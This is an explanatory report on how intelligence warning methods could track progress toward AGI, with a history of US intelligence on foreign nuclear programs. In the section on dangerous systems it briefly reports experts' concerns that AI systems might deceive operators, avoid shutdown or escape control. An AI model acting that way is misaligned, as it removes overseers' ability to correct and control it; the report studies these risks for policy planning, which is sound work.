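# Intelligence warning of progress toward artificial general intelligence

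## What is intelligence warning, and what would be watched in AI?

Intelligence warning is the part of intelligence work that tries to keep a government from being surprised. Analysts decide in advance which dangers matter, watch for signs that one is approaching, and alert those who can act. In the United States, the practice grew out of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and took shape during the Cold War, when the danger was usually a Soviet attack. Some analysts now want to apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Intelligence agencies would watch AI developers abroad for signs that such a system was near, and some proposals would have them watch American developers too.

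Intelligence warning is an old practice, but Proctor (2024), who reviewed the literature and consulted practitioners for *The Warning Renaissance*, found surprisingly little consensus about what it is, even within the 18 agencies of the US intelligence community. Some of them treat warning as a product, some as a duty of every analyst, and some as a habit of mind. *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), the directive that governs the Department of Defense's own warning system, treats it as a communication about dangers. The directive lists technological developments among the things to warn about, alongside attacks and collapsing states, so warning about a technology is not new in principle.

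### From a feared event to an alert

In the classic method, indications and warning, analysts first describe the outcome they fear, concretely enough that they would recognize it. For AGI, one candidate comes from testimony to a Senate subcommittee by Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to one million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. This description is more useful to a warning analyst than "AGI" because it specifies a task, a standard and a quantity.

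Next, the analysts work backward to the steps that must come first. An army must move troops, fuel and ammunition before it can attack, and an AI developer needs chips and electricity to train a leading model. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), Cynthia Grabo, who specialized in warning for some three decades, traces written lists of such steps to about 1948, when the agencies began compiling them for the Soviet Union. She writes that the compilers relied on logic, long precedent, the adversary's known doctrine and its behavior in a recent crisis. No country has a past AGI project to serve as precedent, so a list for AI would rely heavily on logic and on how developers work today.

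Each step on the list is an indicator. Grabo insists on distinguishing this from an indication, which is evidence that somebody is taking the step. Proctor finds that published criteria for a good indicator largely converge on six. It should be timely (it appears early enough to help), observable (collectors can see it), valid (it bears on the feared event), reliable (different observers read it the same way), stable (it keeps its meaning over time) and unique (it does not have many innocent explanations).

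An indicator's uniqueness largely determines how much it should change analysts' estimates. Suppose analysts put the chance of a secret AGI project at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. They then see a sign that is three times as likely if the project exists as if it does not. The odds become 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. If the sign were equally likely either way, the odds would stay at 1 to 19, however dramatic the satellite picture. A large new data center is close to this second case, because companies also build them for ordinary business.

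Managers use the list to decide which satellites, intercepts and sources should look for each item. Somebody also has to record what normal activity looks like, because analysts can spot a departure only from a known baseline. In AI, that baseline changes every few months. Even a good list gives incomplete results. Grabo warns that a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the steps on it, and that collectors will see a still smaller fraction of those. In her account, ticking off items has never produced a warning by itself, and somebody has to judge what they mean together.

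Alert levels put that judgment in a form a busy official can use. The Defense Warning Network, which connects the Pentagon's intelligence bodies, uses a scale of watch conditions in which lower numbers are more serious. Level 4 means an environment in which a crisis could arise, 3 a potential crisis, 2 a probable one and 1 an imminent one. The reasoning behind the scale, Proctor explains, is that as a threat becomes clearer, less time is left to prevent it.

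Telling a decision-maker is also part of the analyst's method. Grabo's axiom is that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has received it. Even that may not be enough. Proctor repeats a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger, the former national security adviser: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me."

China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 shows that many of these steps can go fairly well and the result can still be disastrous. According to Grabo, Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing on October 3 that their forces would enter Korea if American and UN troops crossed the 38th parallel. US analysts saw the buildup in Manchuria, though most of their estimates were probably half the true figure or less. China then took no visible action for three weeks, and the interagency warning committee stated that a Chinese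 decision against open intervention looked increasingly probable. Chinese troops appeared in Korea around October 26. By November 15 the committee had changed its judgment and issued what Grabo considers a substantial warning, though not as strong as it could have been. American and UN forces did not halt their advance or prepare defenses, and the Chinese attacked in force on November 26.

### Strategic warning, intention and forecasts

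The November 15 judgment was a strategic warning, meaning notice of a major threat early enough to change policy. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is imminent or already on its way, such as a radar operator gives. Grabo stresses that strategic warning concerns how probable an action is, which can be clear months before anybody can say when it will come. Other writers cited by Proctor give strategic warning a horizon of six months to two years. Proctor would drop both terms as relics of the missile age and divide the work by function, into searching for new threats and closely tracking known ones. The old distinction still has some use for AI, where strategic warning would be notice that a foreign developer is on course for AGI, and tactical warning would be notice that its finished model is about to attack American networks.

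Military writers usually divide a threat into capability and intention, and under an old rule intelligence should estimate only capability. The Allied command in Korea broke this rule when it advanced on the presumption that China did not mean to fight. Grabo nonetheless thinks that national leaders are entitled to a judgment of both, and points out that capabilities are not so easy to measure either. In the 1950s, for example, US intelligence considerably overestimated Soviet missile forces, in what became known as the "missile gap". She proposes inferring intention from capability, reasoning that states seldom pay for an enormous military buildup they do not expect to use.

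That inference carries over to AI only in part. A company that spends billions on computing may want to build AGI or to sell chatbots and office software, and the same data center can serve both purposes. But several developers, including OpenAI and China's DeepSeek, openly say that AGI is their goal. Much less is publicly known about how close they are or what a government would do with the result.

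A warning also differs from a forecast. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz describes indications and warning as a way of noticing changes in an opponent's posture that make dangerous activity more likely. He argues that it has fallen out of fashion because policymakers and the public have come to expect "specific event predictions" that cover who, where, how, when and why. "AGI will arrive in 2028" is such a prediction. A report that a laboratory has stopped publishing, bought an unusual number of chips and moved its best people onto one project is closer to a warning, though someone still has to judge what the changes mean.

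Sources seem to disagree about how likely a danger should be before analysts warn of it. The Pentagon's warning handbook, as quoted by Proctor, puts "possibilities over probabilities", while Grabo calls warning an assessment of probabilities. The two are compatible if the handbook is advising analysts where to look and Grabo is describing what they should report, but an analyst who reports possibilities without assessing their probability will frighten people needlessly. False alarms also make officials less likely to heed later warnings. But staying silent can do harm too, and *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a CIA training aid for analysts, lists the fear of crying wolf among the reasons they fail to speak up.

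### Who collects what

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the agencies. *What is Intelligence?*, an undated introduction from the director's office (ODNI), lists six types of collection, which overlap a good deal.

Human intelligence comes from people. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits secret sources abroad, but most human collection, as ODNI notes, is done openly by debriefers and military attachés. The CIA also analyzes information of every kind. The National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) manages imagery from satellites and aircraft and combines it with maps and other location data to produce geospatial intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign militaries and manages measurement and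 signature intelligence, which identifies objects by their physical traces. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) looks for foreign spies inside the United States.

Open-source intelligence, the sixth type, draws on what anyone can read or buy, such as newspapers, journals, commercial databases and company websites. The term is unrelated to open-source software. This type plays an unusually large role in AI because researchers publish so much. Satellite pictures may locate a data center, and a technical paper may describe the model trained there, but an agency might need an intercepted communication or a human source to learn whether the next model is much better.

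### What counts as a technological surprise

Intelligence warning fits a technology less neatly than it fits armies moving toward a border, because a technology may surprise leaders without anyone having planned an attack. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, written for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) define such a surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. They divide the possibilities into six categories. The historical cases in the table below are theirs; the AI column adds hypothetical counterparts.

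| Where the surprise lies | Historical case | What it might look like in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence of new science or technology | Penicillin | A learning method that needs far less data |
| Timing | The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949, at least five years ahead of US estimates | AGI arriving years before governments planned for it |
| Novel application | Hobby drones as weapons in Ukraine | A coding assistant that becomes a tool for breaking into networks |
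| Diffusion and adoption | Facebook's growth from a student network into a news source | A powerful model that anyone can download |
| Later effects | Asbestos, useful long before doctors tied it to cancer | Slow damage to professions that train their own successors |
| Compounding and cascading effects | The internet joined to personal computers and smartphones | AI that speeds up the design of chips for more AI |

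A watch for AGI mostly covers the first two rows. Langan Riekhof and Lin suspect that the greater danger is in the lower rows, from unplanned uses and slow systemic disruption. If they are right, an agency could date the arrival of AGI correctly and still leave its government unprepared for the greater danger.

Under Langan Riekhof and Lin's definition, as they acknowledge, a surprise counts as strategic partly because leaders choose to treat it as one. Whether it counts also depends on who was surprised. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the US policy community was shocked, but most AI researchers were not. Papers, patents and commercial activity had already shown what Chinese developers were doing. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame a lack of regular contact between officials and researchers, and the assumption that progress always requires the most advanced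 hardware. Gathering more secret intelligence might not have fixed either problem.

The CIA training aid draws on more than two dozen cases to distinguish three kinds of development. The first is a sudden hostile act, such as Pearl Harbor. The second is the abrupt failure of a system, such as the fall of the Shah of Iran. The third is "tectonic transformation", a cumulative change over years or decades that observers can see but do not grasp until some event exposes its scale. AGI could arrive in this third way. According to the aid, traditional intelligence sources are least useful for this kind of change.

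### What goes into a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, including those their developers have not released. Building one takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and enough electricity to run and cool them. It also takes data, which includes text, computer code, images and, increasingly, practice problems with answers that a program can check. Developers also need algorithms, the methods that turn computing and data into ability, and researchers who know which methods work. The chips and power stations are large physical objects, while an algorithm can fit in a short document or in somebody's head.

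A model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. In the first stage, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, called a token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across trillions of tokens. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. Using the trained model to answer questions or do work is called inference.

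Compute, the computing power that either activity uses, is often measured in total arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the first stage of training is six operations per parameter per token. A model with one trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data would then need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish in about 35 days. Running the model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so in theory the same chips could then produce 20 million tokens a second, enough for 400,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Memory limits make the real figure lower. Still, Mitre's million programmers "at the touch of a button" is more plausible than it sounds, because whoever finishes training such a model already owns the machines to run many copies of it.

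The difference between training a model and running it matters for warning because training usually comes before a new ability exists, so signs of training can give analysts early notice. Analysts can use heavy running to judge the scale of use, which may be commercial. But a rival can skip most of the training by stealing a model or by downloading an open-weight one, whose parameters are public. The number of chips also doesn't determine how capable the resulting model will be. According to the Hoover account, DeepSeek got around its shortage of advanced chips partly by tailoring its software closely to its hardware.

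### Why nobody can say exactly what AGI is

The method's first step, describing the feared outcome, is a weak point because definitions of AGI differ. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a report on using AI to anticipate wars and coups, describes AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed levels instead of a single threshold, rating a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers.

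These definitions differ in substance. "Most tasks" might include plumbing, which "cognitive tasks" excludes. Matching a typical human is much easier than matching the best specialist. It is also unclear whether a system qualifies if it can do each task in a test but cannot be trusted with a month of unsupervised work, or if it costs more than the person it would replace.

Two competent analysts could agree on what current AI systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI is years away or has more or less arrived. In late 2026 the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In May 2026, the news site The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and that nine outside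 mathematicians had verified the proof. To avoid disputes over what counts as AGI, a warning list would have to name particular abilities, such as doing a programmer's job at scale or carrying out AI research without human direction.

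## Why do some analysts want intelligence agencies to track progress toward AGI?

Analysts who want intelligence agencies to track progress toward AGI give four main reasons. A rival could surprise the United States by building it first. A false belief that a rival is close could push the United States into a reckless race. A developer anywhere could produce a system that is dangerous or that nobody can control. And leaders will need time to prepare, whoever succeeds. These reasons overlap, but they affect which developers an agency would track. An agency worried about a rival's breakthrough would look mostly at China, while one worried about loss of control would also have to track developers in California.

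### Surprise by a rival

Mitre's Senate testimony lists five problems AGI could create for national security. One is a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot strike back. Another is a slower shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AGI. Mitre notes that in past military innovation, adopting a technology has tended to matter more than inventing it. AGI could also help nonexperts make dangerous weapons, or act on its own in ways its makers did not intend. The last problem is instability while countries pursue AGI, because governments will respond to what they believe about a rival's progress, even if those beliefs are wrong.

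The argument for watching rivals depends most on the idea that AGI could produce a wonder weapon. If a lead of a few months could decide a conflict, learning of a foreign project a year late would be disastrous. If adoption matters more than a short lead, the country that comes second has time to recover, and its agencies might do better to watch how foreign armies and industries use AI. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he points out that a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research center, criticizes Henry Kissinger and his co-authors for assuming that AGI will be decisive because it can outthink and outfight humans.

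Mitre calls for planning in testimony that does not mention intelligence tracking. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) also use recent history to argue for planning. The September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's foreign policy. Policymakers could foresee many of the underlying trends, they write, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take. Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive. Their examples also suggest a limit to tracking. If the main failure was in planning rather than information, a warning about AGI would be of little use to a government with no plan for it.

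Stokes recommends that the government build the technical means to track the inputs to AGI and to notice when leading models pass important levels of performance. Pairing the two makes sense because inputs give earlier notice and performance shows what a finished model can do. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already here, rather than predicting when it will come, and works out the consequences. He also allows that its emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case no tracking system would detect a clear moment when it emerged.

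Two of his other recommendations would need far more detailed intelligence. He wants the United States to rehearse when and how it might intervene against a Chinese project, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first.

### A race based on a mistake

Overestimating a rival's progress can be as dangerous as overlooking it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government took over AGI development and ran it as a single project, without taking a position on whether it should. She thinks such a project would need a division to track the progress of adversaries, mainly China. Her chief worry is that the project's leaders would wrongly believe they were in a close race.

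Her precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Several of its scientists later believed that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had caused the project's lack of caution. For example, it accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere.

The same thing could happen with AGI. Suppose a thorough safety check takes six months. A project that believes its rival is three months behind will be tempted to skip the check. If accurate intelligence showed that the rival was two years behind, the project would know it had time to do the check. But accurate intelligence would not help if the rival really were three months behind, and it might make the race worse.

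Hastings-Woodhouse suggests tracking how much energy data centers draw from the grid, how well export controls work, how many chips smugglers get past them, and which Chinese organizations and researchers matter most. Some of this requires only public information, which the government could fund think tanks to gather. She also wants the division kept strictly separate from the people building AGI, who might otherwise exaggerate an adversary's progress to justify going faster. That is a good rule even without a central project, since American AI companies may also benefit when officials believe China is close behind.

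### Dangerous systems and time to prepare

Some people who want intelligence agencies to track AGI worry more about what it does than about who builds it. In September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, brought about 80 people from government, industry and research to the US Capitol. According to the federation's resulting report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), participants feared that systems pursuing goals over long periods, with little supervision, could fail in ways that are hard to notice or stop. A system might deceive its operators or avoid being shut down if that helped it reach its goal.

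The report's options include "observable signposts" that a system is approaching a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to automate much of research and development, work alone over long periods, or contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. Participants also suggested watching for an increase in bioweapons activity as AI improves, which would show up among the people misusing AI rather than at the company that made it.

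The report suggests bringing such evidence together in a government-wide hub modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines terrorism intelligence from many agencies. AI companies would get secure channels for reporting incidents. The Federation offers these proposals as options for discussion, and the participants did not individually endorse them. The proposals reasonably reflect what concerned specialists want, but nobody has shown that such a hub would detect a dangerous system in time.

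Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) make the argument about time most clearly in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, though they decline to say whether AGI is near. They observe that the pioneers of a technology are often the people most surprised by its uses. They argue that governments should therefore build an independent capacity to evaluate the worst risks, without waiting for agreement on where AI is heading. The four authors include Philip Zelikow, who directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

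These analysts see two threats, that hostile people or governments might use the most advanced models and that a highly capable model might escape control. They propose an official institution that would work with the leading companies to assess both threats while protecting trade secrets, and would share the work with allies. Britain and the United States have already set up AI safety institutes that could do part of this work. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

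Zelikow and colleagues also want governments to have a playbook ready for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. To use it, officials would need to keep track of the most advanced models so they could decide whether and when to take "extraordinary measures to secure them". Countermeasures also take time to develop, and Zelikow and colleagues compare them to vaccines, which scientists often cannot design without handling the dangerous pathogen.

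Most of this work would be testing models with their makers' cooperation, which intelligence agencies don't usually do. But the proposal also covers hostile states whose methods differ from anything private companies are developing. No American company could provide a model built with those methods for testing, so the government would need intelligence to learn about it.

### When AGI might arrive

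How urgent this is depends on how soon AGI might arrive, and two forecasts from 2026 differ widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

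| Forecast | Milestone | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree that a commercial system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of such tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor | 80 percent chance before 2100; if so, median year 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

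These are different milestones. A company could automate its own research long before AI could do every office job. It could also do so in secret, whereas the panel's milestone requires a product on sale and a majority of panelists who recognize it. An intelligence agency would want to know about the secret automation.

The panel's median year also applies only if AGI arrives this century. In that case, the median expert gives a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2039. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it arrives this century gives an overall chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

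Different definitions do not explain the whole gap, because an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would also outperform 90th-percentile professionals, even if its owner kept it private or it cost too much. The two groups also disagree about the pace of progress, perhaps partly because the panel answered six months earlier. The biggest influence on Lifland and colleagues was a November report by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

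Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he writes that he came to think people were reading too much into them. The findings concern the automation of AI research, and progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli instead used a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or staff they would give up to keep their best models rather than go back to an older one. From their answers, he calculated a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

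There are also reasons to doubt the slower forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The panel's median expert, for example, expected that by the end of 2026 the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80 percent reliability would take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already put an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

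The AI Futures Project changes its forecast dates a great deal. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for roughly that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Revising a forecast in light of new evidence is reasonable, but an agency cannot rebuild its collection plans every few months.

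If the faster forecast is right, the agencies would have to rely largely on the sources and specialists they already have. The usual window for strategic warning, six months to two years ahead, would already have opened. If the slower one is right, the agencies could recruit and train people properly, but a watch list based on today's chips and data centers might be obsolete before it was needed. Even a 20 percent chance by 2039 seems enough to justify some tracking, but the timelines should affect how much other intelligence work the agencies give up for it.

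### Objections

One objection is that AGI is too vague to be an intelligence target. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called it "not a super useful term". One speaker at the Capitol roundtable described it as mental labor limited only by computing power, another as "deception machines" that would leave governments confused, and a third as a system that automates AI research. An agency would look for these in different places, perhaps in data centers, influence campaigns and the laboratories' research.

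The Federation of American Scientists replies that agencies should track what AI systems can do rather than whether they count as AGI. Any usable warning list would have to do this, but analysts would still have to agree on thresholds, such as how much research a system must complete without help, and of what quality, before it triggers an alert.

Critics could also say that secret collection is unnecessary because AI companies announce their own progress. Todd offers some support for this, having found that company leaders' predictions were only a little too optimistic. Public statements are a sensible place to start, but they need checking, partly because they also serve commercial purposes. A commentary in The Center Square (2025) argues that AI laboratories' communications feed a sense that AGI is imminent, which brings them more users, data and revenue. Announcements may also be incomplete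 or wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse notes, for example, that analysts still dispute the training cost reported for DeepSeek's R1 model. And a government that wanted to surprise its rivals would not announce its progress.

A harder objection to answer is that attention from intelligence agencies may militarize a commercial technology. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from an organization Schmidt founded, shows how this could happen. It proposes that the officials who counter the spread of chemical, biological and radiological weapons also cover AGI, and it calls for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others turn against the United States. Once agencies treat AGI as a weapon, foreign governments may hide their companies' work or take more control of it, which would make the work harder to track and more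 dangerous.

Supporters can reply that AI is no longer purely commercial. Chorev and Predd write that Beijing and Washington have both made leadership in AI a strategic imperative. Supporters can also argue that monitoring a technology does not mean controlling it. The hub in the Federation of American Scientists report would coordinate agencies without directing AI development. But it would also combine intelligence with operational planning, and the division that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would write plans for crises, including threats of war. A foreign government that learned of such a body might not believe that it was only monitoring AI.

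## How well did US intelligence track foreign nuclear programs?

Since the Second World War, American intelligence agencies have tried to judge how close foreign governments were to building a nuclear bomb. They usually learned that a country had a program and often found its main buildings. They were much worse at judging when the program would succeed and what the government intended to do.

The buildings mattered because a bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both take large plants to make. A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant separates from the used fuel. An enrichment plant concentrates the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion, often by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges.

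| Case | What US agencies believed | What was true | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, to 1944 | Possibly ahead of the United States | No industrial bomb project | Overestimate |
| Soviet Union, 1949 | First bomb most likely in mid-1953 | Test in August 1949 | Underestimate |
| Israel, 1958–60 | No secret reactor | Reactor under construction | Missed for almost three years |
| China, 1964 | First test after the end of 1964 | Test in October 1964 | Slight underestimate |
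| India, 1974 | Able to test, intention uncertain | Test in May 1974 | Intention missed |
| India, 1998 | No change of policy imminent | Tests in May 1998 | Intention missed |
| Iraq, to 1991 | A limited enrichment effort | A large program using several methods | Underestimate |
| Iraq, 2002 | Nuclear program under way again | Program ended in 1991 | Overestimate |
| Syria, 2007 | A reactor, recognized in 2007 | A reactor, begun around 2001 | Right but late |
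| Iran, 2002–09 | Secret enrichment sites; in 2005, determined to build a bomb | Sites real; organized weapons work halted in 2003 | Sites right, intention overestimated until 2007 |

### Germany and the Soviet Union

American scientists began work on the bomb largely because they feared a German one. Houghton, a historian of wartime scientific intelligence, describes a belief that Germany was significantly ahead. But according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never built an industrial program like the Manhattan Project.

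General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team called the Alsos mission to find out how far Germany's nuclear program had got. Its scientists and officers followed the Allied armies across Europe, seizing papers, materials and eventually the German physicists. In Strasbourg in November 1944, they found what Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. Goudsmit credited the success to arriving before anyone could remove or tamper with the documents, in an account reproduced in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

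The Allies therefore took almost two years to learn that the Germans had given up on a bomb, and they needed an invading army to do it. The discovery barely affected the American project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that there was no German bomb to compete with, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

After the war, the agencies made the opposite error about the Soviet Union. The CIA memorandum *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which Director Roscoe Hillenkoetter sent to President Truman on July 6, 1948, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a first Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as "the most probable date". The Soviet Union tested a bomb on August 29, 1949, ten months before the first date and three years and ten months before the second.

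Later accounts disagree about the size of this error, partly because they count from different dates. Hillenkoetter, counting from mid-1950, told a congressional committee that he had been wrong by only a "few months". A senator called the 1953 date a "very bad mis-estimate". Houghton, counting from 1953, puts the error at almost four years. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the memorandum as evidence of an error of at least five years, but its dates do not support that figure.

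In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, CIA historian Steury (2005) traces the agency's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb back to October 1946. Its analysts gave a range of 1950 to 1953 and described their work as educated guesswork at best. Over the next two years they increasingly favored 1953. Steury observes that further analysis made the estimate more precise but less accurate.

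One reason was that the analysts based their timetable on the American project. It was a poor guide because the Soviets knew from the start that a bomb would work. They also had German scientists, published American reports and spies inside the Manhattan Project. Burr (2009), who edits declassified records at George Washington University's National Security Archive, writes that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. In 1950, CIA analysts still believed the spying had not helped.

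The other reason was that prewar geological surveys suggested the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore, and analysts treated this as hard scientific fact. In the winter of 1946–47, a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. Such calcium is useful for extracting uranium metal. The plant was soon sending 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. According to Steury, only a nuclear use could account for so much calcium of that purity.

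The calcium shipments could have been used to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947, the analysts recognized that this implied two large plutonium reactors, and that the Soviets did not have enough ore to supply them if the analysts' own figure was right. They kept the ore figure and decided that the program must be going badly. But the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about. The calcium was an unusually good indicator because it had hardly any innocent explanation, but the analysts gave more weight to an old survey. Steury suggests that this was partly because most of them were scientists who were not used to relying on secret sources. They also had little support from the rest of their office, which wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them about the Soviet bomb.

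The United States did detect the test after it happened. On September 3, 1949, an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. This triggered the 112th alert of a new detection system. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. Government laboratories and contractors analyzed the dust, and the Navy found more debris in rainwater. By September 22, the Air Force could tell the defense secretary that an atomic bomb had exploded in Asia in late August. Two days earlier, CIA analysts who were out of touch with this work had issued a paper repeating that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

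### Israel's reactor

Israel began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev Desert, in early 1958 with French help. American diplomats in Tel Aviv apparently first heard of it in the summer of 1960, when an American businessman passed on what an Israeli oil executive had told him. That September, the US ambassador flew near the site by helicopter, and someone in the party asked what it was. The Israeli official hosting them said it was a textile plant. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr 2015) includes an interview in which the official says he made this up on the spot.

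The decisive evidence came from Henry Gomberg, an American professor of nuclear engineering who visited Israel in November 1960 as a consultant to its atomic energy commission. He concluded from conversations with scientists there that Israel was secretly building a large reactor of a French type used to make plutonium. On December 8, the agencies formally judged that producing plutonium for weapons was at least one of the project's major purposes.

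The agencies then reviewed why they had taken so long. According to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, the reviewers found that some agencies had held revealing information since April 1958, from sources in France, Norway and Israel. A mid-1959 intelligence report mentioned the site, but analysts discounted it because other statements in it were false. The remaining leads got lost in the bureaucracy.

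The delay probably made a difference. Cohen and Burr argue that if the United States had discovered the reactor two years earlier, or perhaps even one, it might have persuaded France and Norway to stop supplying the project. They consider the failure at least as severe as the later ones in India, where the United States already knew about the main facilities.

Finding Israel's reactor did not establish its purpose. American inspectors visited in 1964 and 1965 and saw no evidence of weapons work. Cohen and Burr write elsewhere that nearly all officials in the Johnson administration wrongly believed Israel had no plans under way to produce plutonium for weapons. Israel became a nuclear power in about 1966, without a known test.

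### China and India

US intelligence came close to predicting the date of China's first nuclear test. In August 1964, new satellite photographs convinced analysts that a facility at Lop Nur, in China's western desert, was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. But they concluded in a special estimate that month that the first test would probably come after the end of the year. China tested on October 16.

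The analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, and the only suitable reactor they knew of could not have made enough plutonium in time. China instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts had already located but did not think was ready to produce material for a bomb. A government has little reason to rush to finish a test site years before it has anything to test, so the preparations at Lop Nur deserved more weight. As with the Soviet calcium, analysts trusted their estimate of a hidden supply over a visible sign that contradicted it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was more cautious and told the public on September 29 that a test might come soon.

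US intelligence agencies followed India's nuclear program closely for decades but failed to warn of its 1974 test or its 1998 tests. The 40 documents published in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson 2006) show that in 1958 the CIA was already considering whether India might build nuclear weapons. The agencies tracked India's reactors, uranium, plutonium and senior scientists in far more detail than public sources allowed.

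Early in 1972, secret sources reported that India was about to test a nuclear device, some saying within the month. Analysts at the State Department warned that India could probably hide its preparations, because Washington was making only a modest effort to look for them. In June, a Japanese diplomat told the Americans that India had decided to test in the Thar Desert. He was right about the place and close to right about the decision, but the Americans discounted his view because it was not his ministry's official position. In August, the agencies put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even".

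US intelligence then largely stopped watching India's nuclear program. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), reporting on the subject fell off during the 20 months before India's test on May 18, 1974. In 1973, an American scientist in Bombay grew suspicious when Indian officials kept him away from people and laboratories, but nobody followed this up properly. Analysts had specifically requested satellite photographs, apparently including some of the desert where India would test, but failed to ask the government's photo interpreters to study them.

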